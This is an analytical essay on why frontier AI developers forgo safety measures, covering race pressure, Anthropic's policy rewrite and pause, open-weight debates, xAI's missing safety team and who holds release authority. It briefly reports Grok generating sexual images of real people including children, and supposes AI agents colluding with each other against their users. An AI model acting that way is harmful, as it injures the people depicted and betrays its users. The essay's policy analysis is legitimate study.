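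Anthropic's main reason for not pausing alone is the collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the field's pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument combines doubt that a lone pause would help with fear of falling behind rivals. The counterfactual test can't separate the two, because both would disappear if every rival paused.

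Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with rivals. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) cited the research organization RAND's finding that the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible". A promise from OpenAI or Google would not change that, though it would let Anthropic take the years it might need without falling behind. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to achieve such security within about two years without pausing or doing something with a similar effect.

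Anthropic's other reason for rewriting the rule was that the old one discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger very expensive protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive to decide that it hadn't. Ambiguous test results made this possible. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests don't establish that it is high. Longer laboratory trials finish after more powerful models are available. Anthropic says it took precautions in the ambiguous cases anyway. Race pressure is only part of this problem, since a pause would be expensive even without rivals. A company could also address the problem by letting outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

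### What the critics answered

Few critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise just because it had made one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that openly abandoning a commitment is better than quietly breaking it later, but that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to drop it, but wants the company held accountable for breaking its promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, says he never believed in the policy. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that a voluntary pause was never one of its core goals.

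Mowshowitz also identifies a substantive change in the new policy, which lets Anthropic cross a threshold first. The old exception applied when someone else had already crossed it and Anthropic's own models would add little risk. He worries that citing competitors will become a "basically universal excuse" for going ahead.

Williams and Freund initially disliked Anthropic's new policy, then came to prefer it to a promise the company wouldn't have kept. But they list commitments Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Anthropic can't easily answer this criticism by pointing to competition, because requiring a board vote would give competitors almost no advantage.

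Nine months later Anthropic slowed down without waiting for other developers to do the same. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Race pressure evidently allows a delay of this length, but it may still rule out the much longer pause that the old policy could have required.

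### Competitor-contingent clauses elsewhere

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening their pause commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

In 2025, the other three companies had already made some of their protections depend on what rivals did. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce it, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser: the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, has no such provision, but its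 definitions have a similar effect. It reserves its highest risk levels for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than one already available may not qualify.

These clauses are worded in terms of risk, with no mention of lost customers. Read literally, they reflect doubt that a safeguard helps if only one company adopts it. OpenAI's clause fits that explanation best because it limits how far the company can follow a careless rival in lowering safeguards. Google's has no comparable limit, so it would also suit a company that mainly feared losing business.

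Competition cuts most directly into the time developers spend on testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, rather than the months it once allowed, and that people familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. These accounts could both be true. Automation can shorten a routine test without making it worse, but it helps less when testers need time to think of unexpected misuses. The report relied on unnamed sources, but it fits race pressure well, since every extra week of testing delays a release. OpenAI's conduct has also varied, as its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 showed.

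### Support for a pause, on conditions

In 2026 several leading developers said they could support slowing down if others did too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development and planned to help build the systems needed to do so. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

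Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that the hacking of Hugging Face in July had forced his company to pause its own training. Altman later said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and one of them, Leo Gao, wrote that developers must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.

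A company doesn't have to act on a conditional promise until the condition is met, so these statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do. Their efforts to bring about the condition are better evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would include limits on the speed of AI development. Williams and Freund had complained in March that Anthropic was doing less to promote stronger regulation than its own argument called for, and the proposal partly addresses their complaint.

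Amodei still calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. The disagreement depends largely on how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a few months of extra work are enough, American companies could slow down together and stay ahead. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, in which case a slowdown in only one country could not last long enough.

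### When "the race" is an excuse

Race pressure can explain the absence of a measure only if rivals gain something when a developer adopts it.

| Measure | What rivals gain if one developer adopts it | Can race pressure explain its absence? |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing until protections are ready | Weeks or years of progress | Yes |
| Long testing before release | Customers during the delay | Yes |
| Filters that block some harmless requests | Annoyed users | Partly, depending on the error rate |
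| Publishing a whistleblowing policy | Almost nothing | No |
| Board approval for risky releases | Almost nothing | No |

Safety measures take engineers and computing power as well as time. Engineers can't improve the model while they are building a filter, and computers can't train its successor while they are running safety tests. This can help explain why companies forgo security work and large evaluations, but not why a company wouldn't post a policy it has already written on its website.

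Competition can also reward caution, which would make r negative. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When new employees say they joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic speeds up the race in capabilities by staying at the front.

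Some public evidence supports Amodei's claim. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. All three companies later weakened their promises to pause, so they may copy each other's weaker commitments as well as stronger ones. Shared political and commercial conditions could also have led them to the same decision.

Whistleblowing policies offer a rough test of the claim that competition keeps developers from adopting safety measures. OpenAI had published its policy, so it could not have gained an advantage over a rival that did the same, yet several competitors kept theirs private. Anthropic was one of them in November 2025, three months before it rewrote its safety framework because of what rivals might do. Anthropic (2026) now publishes its rules for reporting breaches of that framework and for protecting employees who report them.

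## Objections of principle: openness, acceleration and free expression

A developer might refuse a safety measure on ideological grounds even if it were free, worked perfectly and applied to every competitor. Outsiders can sometimes distinguish this objection from race pressure by how a company responds to a law requiring the measure. A company that skips a precaution only because its rivals do should welcome a law that imposes it on everyone, while one that objects on principle should dislike the law more than the voluntary measure, because the law takes the choice away from every developer.

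The most common objections of principle to AI safety measures are that they concentrate power, delay progress, and censor people. Each objection applies to only some measures, though it can sound like a reason to reject safety work in general.

### Openness

The main argument for publishing model weights is that it spreads power more widely. Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the practice in an open letter in July 2024. Time quotes his claim that open source would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". According to the NZ Herald, he also argued that researchers and regulators can examine open systems more easily than closed ones.

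Zuckerberg took the argument further in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. Similarly, one person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost any system, but if everyone had that ability, it would help people repair their systems. He doesn't think a single AI could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict and it would have to favor some over others. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes him as "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

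Computer security offers some support for the argument that attackers and defenders are evenly matched when both have the same model. Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face used widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. The argument is much weaker for biology, where defence is much slower. A company can often fix a software flaw within days and send the fix to every customer, but a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute.

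Zuckerberg accepts that developers should keep reducing the biological and chemical risks of their models, though he would rather control physical materials than knowledge. He also notes that such attacks have been rare, and says that if harmful examples emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". By then, developers could not change the copies that people had already downloaded. His point about rarity is an estimate of probability, so it is closer to disbelief in the risk than to an objection of principle, and evidence could change it.

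Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, doubts that a balance of power would work against AI itself. Fortune (2026) quotes him asking how anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable" when existing models, including Meta's, have hacked other companies. Zuckerberg's answer is many AI agents with different goals that compete with and check each other. This would protect people only if the agents didn't find it easier to cooperate with each other than with their users.

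Even a developer that fully accepts the argument for openness has little excuse for skipping other precautions. It can still test a model before publishing the weights, and it has more reason to do so because the release is irreversible. If it values outside scrutiny, it should also want to publish the test results.

Meta has taken some of these precautions. It published the weights of its model Muse Spark Open in October 2026. According to documentation quoted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without filters. In his essay, Zuckerberg also announced that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release meets them. This is close to the board approval that Williams and Freund wanted from Anthropic.

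The essay's promise of a fully private mode, in which even Meta can't see what users tell their AI agents, does conflict with a known safeguard. Automatic filters could still run, but staff couldn't investigate suspicious conversations. It is hard to see how Meta would then follow Zuckerberg's own advice that developers help the police identify people who misuse their systems. The mode is based on a commitment to privacy, which a company with closed weights could hold just as firmly.

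### Acceleration

Accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible, and they think caution also harms people. The best-known version of their case is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). It argues that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Andreessen calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it been built, "a form of murder". He also blames excessive caution for holding back nuclear power, which he thinks could have supplied almost unlimited energy without emissions.

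Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value. If this is true of AI, other people lose about 49 times as much as the developer when a useful model is released late, so a developer that considers only its own income would be too willing to delay.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord, the founders of the online movement effective accelerationism (e/acc), make a more theoretical version of the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They start from the physical claim that the universe favors arrangements of matter that capture and use energy, including life, intelligence and markets. They then argue that nobody understands a civilization well enough to steer it from the top. In their view, regulators rely on simple models of a chaotic system, and corruption near the top spreads through everything below.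 Under Fisher's theorem in biology, which they also cite, a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. They conclude that society should let many people experiment and let the market select what works, and that heavy regulation reduces the variety that selection needs.

The physics does little to support the conclusion, since being natural doesn't make a tendency good. The argument from variety is better, and is a fair description of how many technologies have improved. But selection works by letting some experiments fail and building on the rest. That works when the failure is a bankrupt start-up, but not if a single failure could kill everyone or leave people unable to correct it.

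The argument is also directed mainly at regulators. A company's own decision to test its models is one of the experiments that e/acc supporters want to protect, so the argument gives the company no reason to stop testing.

Most of Andreessen's case rests on the harm done by delay rather than on a principle, so it doesn't apply to a safety measure that causes no delay. Nobody would die waiting for a filter that took no extra time to build and never refused a legitimate request. When a measure does cause delay, the harm can be weighed against the benefit. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that advanced AI will prevent a million deaths a year and that a pause postpones this by a month. About 83,000 people would die who could have lived. The pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of a disaster killing a billion people by more than about 1 in 12,000.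 An accelerationist can reply that the disaster is much less likely than that, or that a month's pause would do almost nothing to prevent it, but these are doubts about the risk and the measure's efficacy rather than objections of principle. Extra testing by one company would also lead to fewer deaths than a general pause, because people could use other companies' models in the meantime.

Two parts of the accelerationist texts do go beyond objections about cost. Andreessen lists "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of what he calls a campaign against technology, which suggests hostility to safety work as such. Beff Jezos and bayeslord say that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. Someone content for machines to replace humanity can accept that people might lose control of AI without seeing this as a harm to prevent. A developer with that view would refuse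 some safety measures even if they cost nothing. But neither text is by a frontier developer, so they show that such objections exist, not that any company has left a measure unused because of them. Andreessen's firm also invests in technology companies, which gives him a financial reason to want fewer restrictions on them.

Zuckerberg opposes delay because of race pressure between countries. He writes that slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models get ahead, but also that taking more time may be safer if the American lead grows. A committed accelerationist, by contrast, would oppose delay whoever was in the lead, and would oppose a worldwide slowdown most of all.

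### Free expression

Some critics object to safeguards as censorship by a few companies. If people rely on the same few models to help them write, a company that decides which opinions its model will help express can tilt public debate, and users may never notice. In his essay, Zuckerberg describes a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. He calls this kind of training "enforcing a centralized dogma".

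Among the heads of frontier AI developers, Elon Musk is the most closely associated with the free-expression objection. In April 2022, while he was buying Twitter, he wrote that by "free speech" he meant speech that the law allows, and that he opposed censorship that goes far beyond the law.

Two former employees of Musk's AI company, xAI, described a broader hostility to safeguards when they spoke anonymously to The Verge in February 2026. Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness* quotes one of them as saying that Musk was trying to make the company's Grok model "more unhinged because safety means censorship, in a sense, to him", and that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI.

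This is one unnamed person's impression of Musk's motives, and the words "in a sense" leave its meaning open. Former employees may also have grievances. The account followed a run of departures, including that of Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration* also gives Musk's explanation, that some people had to go in a reorganization meant to "improve speed of execution". Musk has also said that safety is everyone's job at xAI and doesn't need a separate department. The account is consistent with Grok's behavior at the time, since the model had generated many sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent.

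Musk's own standard from 2022, which allowed everything within the law, would not excuse those images, because sexual images of children are illegal in most countries. Biological weapons are a harder case, and the one where the objection comes closest to ruling out a protection against catastrophe. Explaining published research on a dangerous virus may well be lawful, so a consistent defender of free expression might object to even an accurate filter that blocked such explanations.

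Dangerous-capability evaluations are different because they don't restrict what anyone can say. A developer can test whether its model would help a novice make a weapon before deciding what the model should refuse. The principle of free expression also supports having a whistleblowing policy, since it applies to employees too. AIWI's table lists xAI's whistleblowing policy as not public. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that a former engineer, Devin Kim, sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it had fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders. If the allegation is true, the firing was inconsistent with the xAI owner's objection to censorship.

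The principle had conflicted with Musk's interests before. In February 2025 Grok blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. If that account is right, the episode is better evidence of weak control over changes to the model than of hypocrisy. Permissiveness may also have been good for business. Tangermann describes xAI's emphasis on adult content as arguably a desperate attempt to keep up with its competitors.

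### What each objection excuses

| Objection | Measures it gives a reason to refuse | Measures it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Keeping weights secret; filters and monitoring that only the developer can control | Capability tests before release, removing hazardous training data, a safety framework, a whistleblowing policy, incident reporting |
| Acceleration | Pauses, long reviews before release, government licensing | Tests during training, filters that cause little delay, weight security, a whistleblowing policy, incident reporting |
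| Free expression | Refusals and filters that block lawful speech | Capability tests, weight security, sandboxes for agents, a whistleblowing policy, incident reporting |

A developer that believed in openness, acceleration and free expression could still test its models during training, report incidents and publish a whistleblowing policy, so these beliefs don't explain why it would do none of them.

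Openness explains even less than the table suggests. Open-weight developers can't enforce filters on downloaded copies, so those filters don't count as measures left unused. The rest of the first row is mostly the decision to publish the weights.

### When Meta caught up

A company's principles are easiest to tell from its interests when the two conflict. Publishing weights suits a developer that is behind, because it wins users and makes it harder for the leaders to charge for access. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters explained Meta's policy this way from the start. Meta can also afford to give models away more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell access to theirs. PPC Land points out that Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay never mentions advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter.

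Once Meta caught up with its competitors, it would be expected to keep publishing the weights of its best models if it had been doing so on principle, and to stop if it had been doing so because it was behind.

In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, which narrowed its gap with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It was Meta's first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.

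Four months later Meta returned to openness, publishing the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promising to do the same for Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026) suggested in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the company might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 but would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

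On October 12, Meta introduced a much stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Three days later, Meta announced Muse Spark Open in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Lambert thinks this model was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with the extra safety training. Meta had kept its promise, but by then it had at least two better models that it did not open.

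Meta closed its weights as it caught up and opened some again after falling behind, which fits commercial interest better than a principle of publishing weights. The license for Muse Spark Open also suggests a commercial motive. Any company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement before it can deploy the model in a product, and Lambert says other prominent open-model developers use similar terms to get a share of the revenue when companies resell access. The term protects Meta's income, though it could also be defended as a check on the largest companies.

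Caution about safety is a third explanation, and it fits almost as well. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes how the company tested the first Muse Spark for chemical, biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks before launching it. Muse Spark Open was weaker than some Chinese models whose weights were already public, so it probably added little danger. Publishing Muse Wonder's weights would have given everyone capabilities they didn't already have. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang cited both security and performance to explain the company's approach. A developer that keeps its best model closed for security accepts that central control is sometimes justified.

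Zuckerberg could reply that his principle was always broad access, and that a closed model provides this if anyone can use it cheaply. That is a fair reading of the 2026 essay, in which he promises free or affordable access to everyone and only "some" open-source models. This principle is weaker than the one in his 2024 letter, and it is compatible with every safeguard a closed developer runs, except perhaps those that would require Meta to monitor activity in the private mode.

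Mistral and DeepSeek also compete with open-weight models, but neither has had to decide whether to give away a model that led the field. Their openness so far could therefore reflect principle, commercial interest or both. Neither motive explains why they still had no full safety framework in July 2026, since Meta published one in 2025 while it was still giving away its weights.

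## Missing capacity and weak internal authority

Mistral and DeepSeek may not have enough people to write a safety framework and carry it out. A shortage of staff, skills or tools is the most obvious capacity gap, but a company can also have a capable safety team with no power to change its decisions. Hiring helps a developer that is short of staff, but it would do little at a company that ignores its safety team.

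### What a safety program needs

A developer needs at least four kinds of specialist to run the known safety measures. Evaluation engineers build the tests and draw out a model's full ability. Experts in biology, chemistry and hacking judge whether the model's answers would help an attacker. Safeguard engineers train the model to refuse, build the filters and watch for misuse. Security engineers protect the weights from theft.

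Outsiders can do part of this work. A small company can hire a testing firm, pay people who find flaws, or start from a free classifier such as HaloGuard. It can't as easily outsource the security of its own computers or the decision about what to do after a bad test result.

Few developers reveal how many people they employ to work on safety. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers how many technical staff were on each of their safety teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+" for what it calls its Safety Center.

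OpenAI's list of teams is the longest, but besides dangerous-capability tests and the oversight and control of its models, it covers several kinds of basic research that a fast follower wouldn't need to copy measures already in use. The long author lists on Anthropic's classifier papers are also a poor guide to how many people a follower would need, because copying a published design takes fewer people than inventing it.

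If 20 people are enough for a basic program, they would be 0.5% of the staff at a company of 4,000 and 10% at a company of 200. A shortage of people is therefore a much better excuse for a small developer than for a large one.

### Developers without a framework

In June 2026 DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no published safety framework, although all four had signed pledges that cover staffing. The three Chinese companies signed a pledge to name a leader responsible for AI safety and set up specialized teams. Mistral signed the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, agreeing to assign roles and provide sufficient resources.

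Z.ai is the easiest of the four to assess because it answered the survey. Its Safety Center works on immediate product safety, such as classifiers and defenses against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its refusal training). The company also reported that it can withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and has tested this. It said it has held a live emergency drill and has a named incident commander and staff on duty around the clock. The institute can't verify such answers, but it credited Z.ai with some meaningful preparation for incidents.

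When asked whether it had deliberately retrained its model for dangerous tasks to see what the model could then do, Z.ai said it had done so only for deception and autonomy, not for biological, chemical or cyber risks. A small team could well explain this, since testing biological capabilities requires biologists.

A lack of staff is a poor explanation for Z.ai's missing safety framework. A company that can keep emergency staff on duty day and night can also write down what it would do if a model failed a test. Z.ai said it has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI safe but hasn't published it because the field is changing quickly and the solutions are uncertain. Those are reasons to revise a plan often, and they are unrelated to staffing.

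Alibaba Cloud divides its safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and the wider Alibaba group's security team. The group is one of China's largest companies, so it could presumably afford a framework as thorough as Meta's. The institute's reviewers gave both Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai slightly better grades for having dedicated safety teams at all. The Chinese developers may also be relying on government rules instead of their own policies.

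Much less evidence is available about DeepSeek and Mistral, neither of which answered the survey. The institute kept DeepSeek in its index partly because of the company's "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research", and Mistral employs people to build military applications. So both can hire skilled staff for work they consider important. This doesn't quite show that they could staff a safety program, because people who are good at training models may know nothing about viruses or computer security.

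Hiring elsewhere in the company is the best clue to whether a developer can't build a safety team or has chosen not to. If it can't, it should have safety jobs it has tried and failed to fill, and its other technical teams are probably struggling to hire too. If it has chosen not to, the other teams will grow while the safety team stays small. The shortage of safety staff is still real in that case, but it results from whatever made the leaders prefer other hires, such as disbelief in the danger or fear of falling behind. There is too little public evidence to tell which explanation fits DeepSeek and Mistral.

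### xAI's missing safety team

xAI is the only American company of the nine with a failing grade. Three people who led parts of its safety work left in the weeks before the scandal over Grok's sexual images of real people, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *When AI Safety Teams Quit*. They were Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who worked on safety in the later stages of training; and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behavior. None gave a reason.

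Jimmy Ba, xAI's head of research and safety, left in February 2026 as part of a larger exodus. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that six of the twelve founders had left and that at least six other researchers left within a few weeks. It adds that the exact reasons are unclear and that AI researchers change jobs often, though rarely on this scale. A source told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026).

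Musk's reply that safety is everyone's job has some merit, because engineers who think about safety while they build a product can prevent problems that a separate team would find too late. But product engineers can't judge whether an answer about a virus is dangerous, and when a task belongs to everybody, each person can easily leave it to someone else.

Lack of money doesn't explain the missing team. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which spent $7.72 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, or about $86 million a day, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. If safety specialists cost $1 million a year each, a team of 50 would cost $50 million a year, less than one day of that spending. The AI business lost $2.5 billion in the quarter, which gave the company a reason to cut costs, but going without such a team would hardly have reduced the loss.

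However, a company that chose not to keep a safety team in 2025 may be unable to rebuild it in 2026, even if it has the money. Specialists who have watched several safety leaders leave, and read that a former colleague called safety a dead organization, may not want to replace them.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim's lawsuit of June 2026 describes a problem of authority at xAI as well as one of staffing. Kim, who now heads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports Kim's allegation that Musk expected xAI to carry out proper safety testing, but that Ba, Kim's supervisor, flouted those instructions and rejected the safety measures Kim pressed for. According to the lawsuit, Ba fired Kim in September 2025, just before the planned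 safety presentation. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

In October Kim told the New York City Council that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) quotes his testimony that his boss had called AI safety useless and said that "AI will kill us all anyway". A SpaceX official at the hearing said she didn't know about the firing.

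These claims come from one side in a dispute over money. If the quoted remark is accurate, though, the speaker thought catastrophe was certain and so saw no point in any precaution. That is an extreme form of doubt that safety measures work, rather than disbelief in the danger or a wish to save money.

Kim's account of Musk seems to conflict with the former employee's claim that Musk saw safety as censorship. Both could be right, because an owner might want his company to test whether its model can help build a weapon and still dislike training the model to refuse rude or sexual requests. Kim also has a reason to say he was following the owner's wishes.

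If Ba alone had been blocking safety work that Musk wanted, the work should have picked up after he left in February. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until early June and found no sign of a meaningful safety team. Four months is a short time to hire one, and xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, so the institute may have missed some progress. But naming someone to lead the rebuilding takes only days, so Ba was probably not the only obstacle.

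In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes between two kinds of rushed developer. A reasonable one takes the danger seriously and does what it can in the time it has. At an unreasonable one, which doesn't take the danger seriously, precautions depend on a handful of employees who do. Extra staff and better tools would directly help the reasonable developer. At the unreasonable one, the few concerned employees can add only measures that barely inconvenience their colleagues, because they will lose any argument about delaying a release. If Kim's allegations are true, he was one of these employees.

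### Who can overrule whom

A company's safety framework should make clear who has the final say in a dispute over a release. The Future of Life Institute compared companies' frameworks and found large differences in how they assign this authority.

| Developer | Who decides on a release | Who can reverse the decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | A safety committee of the board | Leaders can reject the group's advice |
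| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate" governance body, with no final decision-maker named | Nobody named | Unclear who could stop a release against the executives' wishes |
| Meta | The chief AI officer, supported by a director of alignment and risk | The board has general oversight, with no stated power over releases | The director works under the officer who approves the release |
| xAI | Nobody named | Nobody named | A bad test result need not stop a release |

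The institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. One argument for keeping that power is that somebody has to make the final decision, and a group that never suffers the consequences of a delay may object too often. But leaders under pressure to ship may overrule the group whenever its advice is inconvenient. OpenAI's board committee receives information about these decisions and can change them, which provides some protection if its members are willing to confront the people who run the company.

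Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its framework. The framework lists several councils that may review a plan for dealing with a dangerous model, but it doesn't make clear which one makes the final decision. DeepMind can therefore implement the whole framework and still leave its safety staff unsure whom they have to convince.

Meta's arrangement is clearer, and it requires the chief AI officer to give the director of alignment and risk enough people, money and computing power. But to delay a release, the director has to persuade the executive responsible for Meta's AI work. Zuckerberg promised in August to give the board's independent directors a say over releases, which would partly address this problem.

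xAI's framework, from August 2025, assigns "risk owners" to reduce particular risks. It also says that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks found by a given test. Every developer weighs benefits against risks in some way, and a reasonable person could release a model after one poor result. The trouble is that the framework names nobody to do the weighing, so no particular person has to answer for the outcome.

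At Anthropic, by comparison, the policy in force in April 2026 required the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve releases, and the chief executive made the final judgement. If the case for going ahead depended heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors, also had to approve it. This made it harder to use competitors as the universal excuse that Mowshowitz worried about. In other cases the two bodies were told of the decision, but it is unclear whether they could veto it.

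All of this describes formal authority. A chief executive who can dismiss the head of safety can in effect override that person's decisions, a power that no framework mentions. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that safety standards can stop a release there, but it doesn't show whether the safety staff had to persuade the leaders or the leaders agreed with them from the start.

### Normalization of deviance

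Safety staff can also lose influence without anyone overruling them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term *normalization of deviance* for a gradual process in which people break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and they come to see the breach as normal. She developed the idea from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and Barkett and colleagues apply it to AI companies.

*Challenger*'s booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, to keep hot gas from escaping. Engineers had openly documented gas eroding the seals on earlier flights. But each shuttle came back safely, and managers took this as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that freezing weather could make the seals fail. NASA had already postponed the launch several times. By then the engineers had to prove that the flight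 was unsafe, when NASA should have had to prove that it was safe. They couldn't, so the launch went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

This differs sharply from Kagan and Scholz's amoral calculator, who knows the rule and breaks it because doing so is profitable. NASA's managers believed the launch was safe. A calculator has a reason to hide a breach, but people who have drifted from the rule write the breach down because it no longer looks like one to them. The threat of a fine would influence the calculator but might never occur to people who have drifted.

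Small cuts can greatly reduce testing time without anyone deciding on the total reduction. Suppose a company gives its testers 60 days with a new model, and before each later release somebody finds a good reason to cut the time by 15%. After ten cuts, the testers have about 12 days. A manager who had proposed going straight from 60 days to 12 might have met strong resistance. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testing time had shrunk from months to days, which is consistent with this kind of drift but equally consistent with a single deliberate decision.

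Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind normalization, and argue that all of them now operate at frontier AI developers.

**Production pressure** makes safety work look like an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof to those who want to wait. It overlaps with race pressure, under which a manager can see that the careful option is safer and still reject it because of competition. Production pressure, however, changes what the manager regards as careful. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only "after some period of broad internal use" of the model. Internal use was therefore the default, and somebody would have needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI was the only company to disclose the timing of outside testing relative to internal use, so others may do the same or worse.

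**False assurance from past success** means treating the absence of a disaster as proof of safety. A safe release is some evidence of safety, though very weak evidence about rare disasters, so Barkett and colleagues go slightly too far in calling the inference invalid. If every release carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, a company would still have a 60% chance of making ten releases without one. To be 95% confident that the chance was below 1%, it would need about 300 releases without a catastrophe. Even that figure assumes that all the models are equally dangerous, but each new model can usually do more than the last.

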